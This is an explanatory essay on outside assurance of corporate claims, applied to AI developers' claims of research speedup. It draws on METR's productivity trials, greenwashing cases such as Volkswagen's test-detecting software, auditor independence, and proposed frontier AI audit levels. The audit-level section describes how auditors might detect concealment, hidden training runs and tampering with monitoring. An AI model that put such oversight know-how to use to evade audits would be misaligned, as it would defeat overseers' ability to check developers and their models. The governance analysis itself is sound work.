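METR, which evaluates AI models, has used the same approach to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Because the programmers defined the tasks first, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

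The researchers reported the percentage change in time, which converts into a speedup as follows.

| | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The programmers believed that AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time ran from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown was quite uncertain, but even a 2% increase is far from the speedup they believed they had.

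The slowdown result is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result might not apply to other settings or later systems. The programmers' misjudgment of AI's effect on their work is more relevant today. They made it despite knowing their projects well, having just worked both with and without AI, and having reported their own times for each task. The Anthropic researchers who estimated a fourfold gain in the company's March 2026 poll had to imagine the work without AI.

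The trial shows that sincere, well-informed people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, so an assurance provider shouldn't treat agreement among staff as strong evidence of a speedup. But one trial with 16 people can't provide a correction factor for the fourfold estimate, which comes from a different company using much better models.

### Why the comparison became harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4%, a speedup of 1.04. The confidence intervals for the change in time both included zero, ranging from −38% to +9% for the returning programmers and from −15% to +9% for the new recruits.

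METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder.

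Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine would each take 10 hours without AI and 9 hours with it, and the tenth would take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. All ten would take 110 hours without AI and 83 with it, a speedup of 1.33. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speedup would be only 1.11.

There were problems even with the tasks that people submitted. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Programmers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to report how long each task took. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, or that AI had changed which tasks they attempted. Similarly, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that nobody would have made by hand.

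METR thinks that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards the trial as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speedups from 5% to 25%, depending on the kinds of task and programmer. People's own estimates remained much higher. Technical workers estimated in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable, according to a METR chart in VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, though value is not the same as speed.

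METR has suggested several ways around the problem. It could run shorter and better-paid experiments, which more people might tolerate. It could set the tasks itself so that participants couldn't hold any back, but the tasks would then be less realistic. Or it could assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would reduce the problem of participants holding back tasks, but even fewer people would volunteer, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

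An AI developer has an advantage over METR because it can instruct its own staff to take part in an experiment. But the larger the speedup, the more the experiment delays the work. If AI makes a team twice as fast, doing a random half of its tasks without AI would make the work take 50% longer. If AI makes the team four times as fast, the work would take two and a half times as long. Doing only one task in twenty without AI would add just 15% even at a fourfold speedup, but the company would then need many more tasks to get a precise estimate.

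## Greenwashing failures and what assurance missed

Forest carbon credits are hard to check because nobody can observe the deforestation a project prevented. But outside checkers have also missed problems that anyone could have observed, such as a car's exhaust or a factory's barred windows. The four best-known cases went wrong in different ways, and a remedy for one would have done little to prevent the others.

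| What went wrong | Case | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently no outsider checked the claim | DWS, an asset manager | Greenwashing |
| The checked figures left out the problem | Volkswagen | Greenwashing, and fraud against regulators |
| The certifier signed under pressure from its client | Vale's dam at Brumadinho | Safety certification, which Vale then used to reassure investors |
| The inspection was too shallow | Ali Enterprises, a garment factory | Safety certification |

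The two certification cases provide little evidence about the accuracy of assured figures, but they are relevant because certifiers, like assurance providers, work for a paying client who gives them limited time and hopes for a clean result.

### A claim that apparently no outsider checked

DWS, which is majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, told clients that it was a leader in environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing. It also told them that its staff followed specific policies for considering ESG factors when they researched and recommended investments.

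The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) announced that DWS's American subsidiary had not adequately followed parts of its ESG policy from August 2018 until late 2021, and that it lacked adequate procedures for ensuring that its public statements about ESG products were accurate. The subsidiary paid $19 million over these findings without admitting or denying them. The other $6 million was for failures in its anti-money laundering controls. Earlier SEC penalties for similar conduct were $1.5 million for BNY and $4 million for Goldman Sachs's asset manager, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG*.

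The German case took longer. Frankfurt prosecutors investigated DWS with the federal police for several years, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Historically high ESG-fine in Germany for 'greenwashing'* (2025), and raided it in 2022 and 2024. They fined it €25 million in April 2025. AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) quotes the prosecutors as finding that claims such as "ESG is an integral part of our DNA" did not match reality. The offence was negligence, according to ESG Dive. DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant". Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025) reports that DWS had already set the money aside, so the fine did not affect its results for the quarter.

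The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Asset Management Unit Pays €25M Greenwashing Fine* (2025) traces the case to allegations in August 2021 from Desiree Fixler, DWS's former sustainability chief. The SEC's announcement mentions no outside check of the ESG claims, though there may have been one. If so, it didn't prevent three years of misleading statements. Stradley Ronon notes that the SEC alleged no material misstatements in DWS's financial disclosures or its funds' prospectuses, the documents that auditors and lawyers usually read most closely.

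Assurance providers could have checked only some of what DWS told its clients. No provider can test whether ESG is in a company's DNA, and "leader" means nothing without a rule for ranking asset managers. But a provider could easily have tested whether analysts followed the policy, by looking at a random sample of investment recommendations for the ESG analysis it required. If a fifth of all recommendations lacked that analysis, a sample of ten would have had an 89% chance of including at least one that did.

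DWS had little reason to buy an outside check because it could sell its products without one. The obstacle was therefore a weak incentive rather than the difficulty of the work.

### Figures that left out the cars

Volkswagen did buy assurance. Its brochure *Sustainability 2014 at a Glance* (2015) set the goal of becoming the world's most sustainable carmaker by 2018, and in the United States it sold diesel cars as "clean diesel". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how those cars passed their emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers realized they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognized the standard test, in which a car follows a published pattern of speeds on rollers. The car ran its emissions controls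 in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit.

Volkswagen put this software in about 590,000 American cars from model years 2009 to 2016. It later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected, according to *Paul Suff looks at Volkswagen's sustainability report in the light of Dieselgate*.

The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) provided assurance on Volkswagen's sustainability reports during these years. Its statement in the *Sustainability Report 2011* (2012) gives "moderate" assurance, which a footnote equates with limited assurance under ISAE 3000. PwC had given the same level on the 2009/2010 report. Online summaries of the *Volkswagen AG 2013 Sustainability Report* and the *Volkswagen AG 2014 Sustainability Report* also list limited assurance, and the 2013 summary names PwC.

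Volkswagen chose which figures PwC would check. For 2011, it chose ten pages of figures, excluding three items about staff. These covered sales, employees, accidents, energy, water, waste and emissions. PwC interviewed the people who compiled the data, examined the reporting systems, tested controls, checked whether the figures were plausible by comparing them, and visited six sites. It found nothing to suggest that Volkswagen had failed to prepare the figures properly.

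Those ten pages do include NOx emissions, but only from Volkswagen's factories, which emitted about 4,430 tonnes in 2011, or 523 grams per vehicle produced. The report's index, which shows where the report covers each disclosure in the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, points to this factory figure for NOx emissions.

A rough calculation shows how much this left out. The American limit for most of these cars was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile. At 12,000 miles a year, a car that met the limit would emit 0.84 kilograms a year, more than the factories emitted to make it. A car at ten times the limit would emit 8.4 kilograms a year, and one at 40 times the limit would emit about 34.

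The report gave the average carbon dioxide emissions of Volkswagen's new European cars, which had fallen from 164 grams per kilometre in 2007 to 137 in 2011. It gave no figure for nitrogen oxides, the emissions on which Volkswagen was cheating.

PwC also reviewed how Volkswagen decided which sustainability issues were important enough to report, and called the result "complete and understandable". This conclusion looks bad in hindsight, but PwC had no obvious reason to suspect the cars, because regulators had approved them. The regulators' routine tests had not revealed the problem either. If Volkswagen had reported its cars' NOx emissions, a provider doing limited assurance would probably have compared the figure with the official test results and found that they matched. To learn more, the provider would have had to measure the exhaust on a real road.

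Researchers at West Virginia University did that for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, and published their results in March 2014. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits their work with prompting the official investigation. Volkswagen staff then gave regulators false technical explanations for about 18 months, until the company admitted the truth in September 2015. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It had already agreed to U.S. settlements worth $15.7 billion.

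People took too much reassurance from the figures PwC checked, though none of this shows that those figures were wrong. In the opening letter of its 2011 report, Volkswagen said it had the report "audited" to give readers maximum transparency, although PwC had done only limited assurance on selected figures. Škoda Auto, one of the group's brands, did not seek assurance on its own report for 2013 and 2014 because its data also went into the group's report, which had external assurance.

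Other outsiders were just as reassuring. The Global Reporting Initiative gave the 2011 report its top rating, A+. The 2009/2010 report lists the diesel Jetta's American "Green Car of the Year" award among its highlights, two pages before PwC's statement. The magazine behind the award withdrew it in 2015.

PwC kept the work. It gave limited assurance on the company's nonfinancial report for 2017, as Volkswagen (2018) records.

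### A certificate signed under pressure

On 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, and released a wave of mud that killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The dam held tailings, the wet waste left after a mine separates the ore.

Brazilian law required an outside engineer to declare regularly that the dam was stable. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had signed declarations in June and September 2018. Its engineers had calculated the dam's factor of safety, which is the strength of the structure divided by the forces acting on it:

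factor of safety = strength available / strength needed to stay standing

A dam with a factor of safety below 1 is expected to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09, a margin of 9%, for the kind of sudden collapse that later happened. Experts Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3, a margin of 30%. The margin has to be large because engineers estimate the strength of the mud from a limited number of samples.

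In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer warned colleagues by email that the dam would probably not pass and that Vale would press them to sign anyway. Later that year another engineering firm, Tractebel, declined to declare the dam stable, and Vale turned to TÜV SÜD for the September declaration. Brazilian prosecutors later alleged that Vale rewarded firms that cooperated and dropped those that did not. In January 2020 they charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

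This began as a failure of safety certification, but it came close to greenwashing when Vale used the certificates to reassure investors. In a complaint filed in April 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Vale had obtained fraudulent stability declarations and then told investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams were certified stable. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the case in March 2023. In 2021, it had settled with Minas Gerais and other authorities for 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion).

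The claim that every dam had a certificate may well have been literally true. An assurance provider could have asked for the list of dams, matched each one to a signed declaration and confirmed the 100% figure. To discover that the figure was misleading, the provider would have had to read the calculations behind the declarations or ask whether any firm had refused to sign one.

TÜV SÜD's engineers already had the number that should have led them to refuse to certify the dam at Brumadinho, so more testing would not have solved the problem. They needed to be able to refuse without losing the client, which is difficult when the client chooses and pays the certifier.

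### An inspection that missed the exits

A fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers on 11 September 2012. Many could not get out because exits were locked and windows had iron bars. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, including health and safety, child labour and working hours.

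RINA, an Italian certification company, issued the certificate but had relied on a local partner to inspect the factory.

The cause of the fire was disputed for years. Early official inquiries pointed to an electrical fault, but later investigators concluded that it was arson connected with extortion, and in 2020 a Karachi court sentenced two men to death. Whatever the cause, the exits largely determined how many people survived. No inspector could have been expected to predict arson, but a safety inspection should cover exits.

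Why the inspection failed is less clear. Managers can unlock doors for a visit and lock them again afterwards, and workers who fear for their jobs may not mention it. But iron bars are hard to hide, so either the inspectors did not look properly or they saw the bars and did not treat them as a reason to refuse the certificate.

The factory's main customer, the German clothing retailer KiK, agreed in 2016 to pay a further $5.15 million in compensation. The certifier, RINA, denied wrongdoing. An Italian government office that handles complaints against multinational companies tried to mediate, but RINA did not sign the resulting agreement.

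The failures at Ali Enterprises and Brumadinho needed different remedies. An unannounced visit to the Ali Enterprises factory, or interviews with workers away from it, might well have revealed the locked doors. Another inspection would not have helped at Brumadinho, because TÜV SÜD disregarded the evidence it already had.

### Whether assured reports contain fewer errors

People remember these four cases because they ended in disaster or large fines, so the cases can't show how often assurance works. Researchers study that by comparing many companies with and without it.

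Researchers who study assurance rarely know the true figures, so they need an observable proxy for accuracy. A common one is the restatement, in which a company publishes a new figure for an earlier year. For example, Volkswagen's 2009/2010 report put its factories' 2008 NOx emissions at 2,681 tonnes, but its 2011 report put them at 2,448 tonnes, 9% less. The later report attributes changes in earlier years' NOx data to "modifications in the presentation of the reported data", which does not make clear whether Volkswagen corrected a mistake or changed its method.

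*Restatement of CSR Reports* (Pinnuck, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) found that companies frequently restated their social and environmental figures, often by large amounts.

Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality*, found that companies with assurance restated their reports more than companies without it. They attributed this to assurance providers discovering errors in earlier reports and prompting companies to update their definitions and methods. On this view, more restatements reflect closer checking rather than less accurate reporting.

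To see how this could happen, suppose 100 companies have assurance and 100 do not, and 30 companies in each group made an error in last year's report. Assurance providers find 60% of the errors in the first group, while companies in the second group notice only 10% of theirs.

| | With assurance | Without assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with an error last year | 30 | 30 |
| Companies that find it and restate | 18 | 3 |
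| Companies with an error that nobody has found | 12 | 27 |

The assured companies restate six times as often, yet fewer than half as many of them still have an error.

Michelon, Patten and Romi (2019) are more sceptical in *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices*. They consider whether restatements help to establish assurance as a worthwhile service. A provider in its first year with a client has an interest in finding something to change, and revising a definition is easier than finding a serious error. Counting restatements therefore isn't enough, because researchers also need to know how many corrected real mistakes, how large those mistakes were, and whether they had made the company look better.

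Other studies score the reports themselves. *Evidence of assurance enhancing the quality of voluntary environmental disclosures* (Moroney, Windsor and Aw, 2012) found that Australian companies with assurance scored higher on the quality of their environmental disclosures. But such scores mostly reward covering the right topics in enough detail. Volkswagen's reports did very well by similar standards. The company noted in its 2014 annual report that it had again ranked very highly in the most important international sustainability ratings.

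Another problem with all these comparisons is that most of the companies chose to buy assurance. Suppose the companies that buy it tend to be more careful, so that 15% of them make errors, compared with 30% of the rest. Assurance would then appear to have halved the error rate even if the providers found nothing.

The bias can also go the other way. *Assurance on Sustainability Reports* (Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua, 2009) found that companies were more likely to buy assurance if they had a greater need to make their reports credible, as in industries with large environmental or social effects. Mines and power companies have more complicated emissions to measure than law firms, so they may make more errors with or without assurance. A study could then make assurance look useless, or even harmful, when it was helping. Researchers can adjust for a company's size and industry, but not easily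 for how conscientious its managers are.

In *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, Berg, Huidobro and Rigobon (2024) followed the same companies over time and found that they tended to report higher emissions relative to their size once they had assurance. This is some of the more persuasive evidence that assurance makes a difference. Correcting random errors should lower reported emissions about as often as it raises them, so the increase suggests that the unchecked figures were too low. But companies may improve their measurement systems when they buy assurance, and the new systems might have found the missing emissions anyway.

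Compulsory assurance should eventually give better evidence. Australia is phasing in its requirements by company size, so researchers will be able to compare companies just above a size threshold, which must have assurance, with similar companies just below it. The companies will not have chosen which group they are in, though the comparison will be imperfect because larger companies must also start reporting earlier.

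Based on the research so far, assurance probably leads companies to find and correct some errors, but nobody has a good estimate of how many, and the studies provide very little evidence about deliberate deception.

### The errors that readers never see

Assurance providers can fairly object that a list of well-known failures leaves out their successes, which the public doesn't see. When a provider finds a large error in a draft and the company corrects it, there is no scandal, and the published figure looks like any other. Some managers may also refrain from inflating figures because they expect someone to check them.

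This is a good reason not to conclude from Volkswagen or Brumadinho that outside checks are worthless. It is much weaker as evidence that assurance works, because a provider that prevented nothing could make the same argument. Deterrence also works only on the figures the provider checks. A Volkswagen manager who expected PwC to examine the factories' emissions had a reason to report them accurately, but the engineers who wrote the test-cheating software had nothing to fear from that engagement.

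PwC's published statements give a rare glimpse of what assurance providers find. In 2009 it recommended that Volkswagen specify its definitions and calculation steps, build more controls into its reporting and continue automating how it combined data. In 2012 it still recommended more automation and more standardized data collection. PwC had evidently found real weaknesses that Volkswagen had not fully fixed three years later.

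Providers could support their case with the errors they already report to managers in each engagement. If companies published the number and size of the corrections, researchers could measure what assurance prevents. An AI developer could publish its corrections too. If its draft had claimed a 60-fold increase in code and the provider's work had reduced this to 45-fold, readers would learn more from the correction than from a statement that nothing had come to the provider's attention.

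## Independence and access

An assurance provider has to see the evidence and be free to report what it finds. A company that chooses and pays its provider, and controls the records, can interfere with both.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

A provider is independent in fact if only the evidence influences its conclusion. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would have no reason to doubt this. An engineer whose sister owns a tile factory might check the factory's electricity figure honestly, but a bank that relies on the figure can't know that. Nobody can inspect a provider's state of mind, so most of the detailed rules are about independence in appearance.

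The international code of ethics for accountants tells firms to look for particular threats to their independence.

| Threat | How it arises | What it might look like at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The provider gains from a favorable conclusion | The developer supplies a fifth of the provider's income |
| Self-review | The provider checks its own earlier work | The provider designed the survey behind the speedup figure |
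| Familiarity | The provider is too close to the client to question it | The provider's staff have shared an office with the researchers for two years |
| Intimidation | The client puts pressure on the provider | The developer hints that a critical report will mean less access next time |

Vale allegedly intimidated the engineers who certified its dam at Brumadinho. The code also names a fifth threat, advocacy, which arises when a provider promotes its client's interests, for instance by helping to sell the client's shares. A firm that finds a threat has to remove the cause, reduce the threat with a safeguard such as an outside reviewer, or turn down the work.

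The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) issued the International Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance (IESSA) in January 2025, to take effect at the same time as ISSA 5000. The board wrote them for all assurance providers, accountants or not, and made them as strict as the rules for financial audits. A provider may not own shares in its client. If the client is a listed company, the provider may not sell it advice that could lead the provider to check its own work, and the person leading the engagement must step aside after seven years. A provider that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for five years in a row must normally give up the engagement. However, the board has no authority over non-accountants, so the rules bind them only where a regulator or another standard requires it.

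IESSA would not apply to an acceleration claim, because research speed is not sustainability information. An accountant checking such a claim would follow the code's general rules for other assurance work, which list the same threats but contain fewer outright bans. Neither set of rules changes who chooses and pays the assurance provider.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company picks and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory normally hires. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233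 of 473 factories to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one. Auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee negotiated with the factory. After some of the audits, a second team of engineers visited the factory without warning the auditor and remeasured the same pollutants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

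Audits under the old system were very unreliable. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when about 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they made up some numbers so that factories would pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where they did not lose business for being honest. A few incompetent or dishonest auditors therefore do not fully explain the false reports under the old system.

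The factories' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 of the standard deviation across factories. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, presumably because the regulator was most likely to punish them. An honest report about an AI developer might have less effect, since no regulator penalizes exaggerated speedup claims.

The experiment can't separate the effects of random auditor assignment, central payment and possible second visits, because every factory in the new system got all three. The accuracy bonus was added a year later for all the auditors in the new system, so its effect can't be separated from that of their year of experience. The fixed fee also covered the cost of a proper audit, which the going rate often did not, so some of the improvement may have come from better pay.

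Much of the benefit of the Gujarat system could have come from the second visits rather than from paying auditors out of a central pool. If a second team rechecks even one report in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten will probably have at least one of them rechecked. An AI developer that kept choosing and paying its own evaluator but accepted surprise rechecks would adopt part of the Gujarat system, and nobody knows how much of the benefit it would get.

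### When evidence is missing

Even an independent provider may be unable to get the evidence it needs, which the standards call a scope limitation. For example, a flood may destroy the records, the provider may arrive after the event it needed to watch, or the company may refuse to hand something over.

Suppose the tile factory's owner has lost all the records for its solar panels, which supposedly generated 3,300 of the 41,300 megawatt-hours the site used. The provider first looks for other evidence, and might estimate the output from the size of the panels and local sunshine data. If the estimate is good enough, there is no scope limitation. Otherwise, the provider has three options under ISAE 3000.

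The provider gives a qualified conclusion when the gap is material but confined to one part of the figure. In this case, it would write that the total is properly stated except for the possible effects of the solar electricity, which makes up 8% of the total. If the owner had also lost the grid bills and the utility would not confirm the amounts, the gap would affect the whole figure, and the provider would issue a disclaimer, expressing no conclusion. The provider can also withdraw from the engagement where the law allows. Withdrawal leaves the bank with the least information, since it may never learn why the report didn't arrive.

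None of these outcomes implies that the 41,300 is wrong. A disclaimer means only that the provider doesn't know whether the figure is right. A provider that had found a material error would say so, and would issue an adverse conclusion if the error affected the whole figure.

The company's reason for withholding evidence doesn't change what the assurance provider can conclude. An AI developer may have good commercial reasons for keeping its training methods secret, but a provider that needed to see them still lacks that evidence, just as it would if the records had been destroyed. If the developer announces the restriction in advance, and it is serious enough that the provider would probably have to disclaim a conclusion, the provider normally shouldn't take the job.

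The owner of the tile factory might offer to sign a letter confirming that the panels generated 3,300 megawatt-hours. Providers do ask for letters like this, in which managers must state that they take responsibility for the figure and have handed over all the relevant information. If managers refuse, the provider will usually disclaim or withdraw. But under ISAE 3000 the letter can't replace other evidence that the provider could reasonably expect to exist, because it only repeats the claim being checked and comes from someone who wants that claim to pass.

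Honest managers can also be mistaken. The programmers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had made them faster, so they could have signed a letter about their speedup in good faith.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit of an AI developer gives. In the safety and security audits they have in mind, outsiders with access to confidential information verify the company's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they have a stake in the idea.

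| Level | Duration | Access | Ability to detect deception | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface; some internal documents; key staff | None if the company conceals something intentionally | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; computing records; staff across departments | Catches cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
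| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Catches most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Catches deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

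Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs they give are guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 looked impossible. They designed AAL-4 for situations where the parties don't trust each other at all, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

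AAL-1 is also called limited assurance, like the accountants' lower level, but it involves less checking of the company's own statements. An accountant giving limited assurance on the tile factory's electricity has to reconcile the reported total with the underlying records. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests on the AI model but accepts what the company states about itself largely at face value, so on those matters it has little more evidence than the owner's letter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level would not qualify as an audit in some other fields. The two kinds of limited assurance still lead to similar-sounding conclusions. In the paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditors "found no evidence" after three weeks of looking that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

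AAL-2 is closer to reasonable assurance. The auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, for instance by rerunning some of the company's tests, and can state positively that the company followed its own release procedure. However, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, whereas a provider giving reasonable assurance has to allow for managers overriding the controls. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further than reasonable assurance, under which a careful provider may still miss a well-organized fraud.

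The scales also measure different things. Limited and reasonable assurance describe confidence in a particular conclusion, however narrow, while the AALs also reflect breadth, because higher levels cover more of the company. The main risk the paper identifies is that an auditor will be right about the part it examined and wrong about the whole. A developer might open its best-behaved public model to inspection while running a riskier one internally, much as Volkswagen had its factories' figures checked but not its cars' exhaust. Similarly, a developer that wanted to show off its research speed could open only its most accelerated team to inspection.

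These audits don't cover research speed, but an auditor checking it would need some of the same records, most obviously those of computing use. Anthropic has called computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that tracking its use is technically hard and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take a company's claims about it on trust. Both could be right, because a machine's log can accurately record what that machine did, but an auditor also needs to know that it has seen every machine's log. The same problem of completeness arose with the shops' emissions.

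The independence rules get stricter at higher assurance levels. AAL-1 requires little more than the usual disclosure of conflicts. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and bars auditors from depending too heavily on one client. AAL-3 is the first level that requires the audit to be funded by someone other than the company under audit. The paper recommends AAL-1 and AAL-2 for now, so a developer could still pay its auditor.

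Those fees are large for a small organization. An evaluator with an annual income of $5 million would get 20% of it from one client if it did a $1 million AAL-2 audit. That is above the 15% at which accountants' rules for listed clients become stricter. The evaluator could lower that share by working for several AI companies, but only a few need this kind of audit, and all of them might prefer a lenient auditor.

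### The White House accord

Six AI companies have now promised to hire an outside party to assess their internal controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control to which the accord commits the companies. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

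The commitments originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies say only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has set a date by which an auditor must finish or publish anything.

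The order of these deadlines is odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably test. An assurance provider would have to see the criteria before accepting the work. An auditor brought in early could warn the company that a planned control would be impossible to test, but an auditor that helps design the controls will later be checking its own work.

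Audit firms have complained that the accord doesn't say who may perform the audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and methods, and independent review of auditors' work.

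Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, also wants rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) describes a credible audit market as protecting both the public and careful auditors, whom careless competitors would otherwise undercut.

Both firms would benefit commercially from these rules. Minimum qualifications would probably favor established auditors over new competitors, some of which may know much more about AI models. But the worry about undercutting is reasonable, and the old system in Gujarat shows what undercutting can lead to. A lax auditor has an advantage if the company under audit chooses its auditor and customers can't tell a rigorous audit from a lax one.

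The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that doesn't sell audits, had already raised a similar concern in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A developer accused of negligence could point to its auditor, and almost any auditor would qualify under the accord.

The accord is also about safety controls, so a company could comply with all of it and still publish any claim about how much AI speeds up its research.

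### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions as people make them and talk to staff. This could solve several problems that outside checkers have had, because an evaluator who is in the building every week is harder to mislead than an inspector who visits once, and can notice things nobody thought to report.

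The first partner was Accenture, a large consulting company, which will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. An AAL-3 audit costs little by comparison, at several million dollars a year, so cost is unlikely to prevent a company like Anthropic from having one.

Funding is a harder problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though the company concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. A pool would resemble the one in Gujarat, especially if the people running it also chose the evaluators. Accenture has another conflict of interest, because a damaging report on Claude could hurt its sales. It helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group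 with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients.

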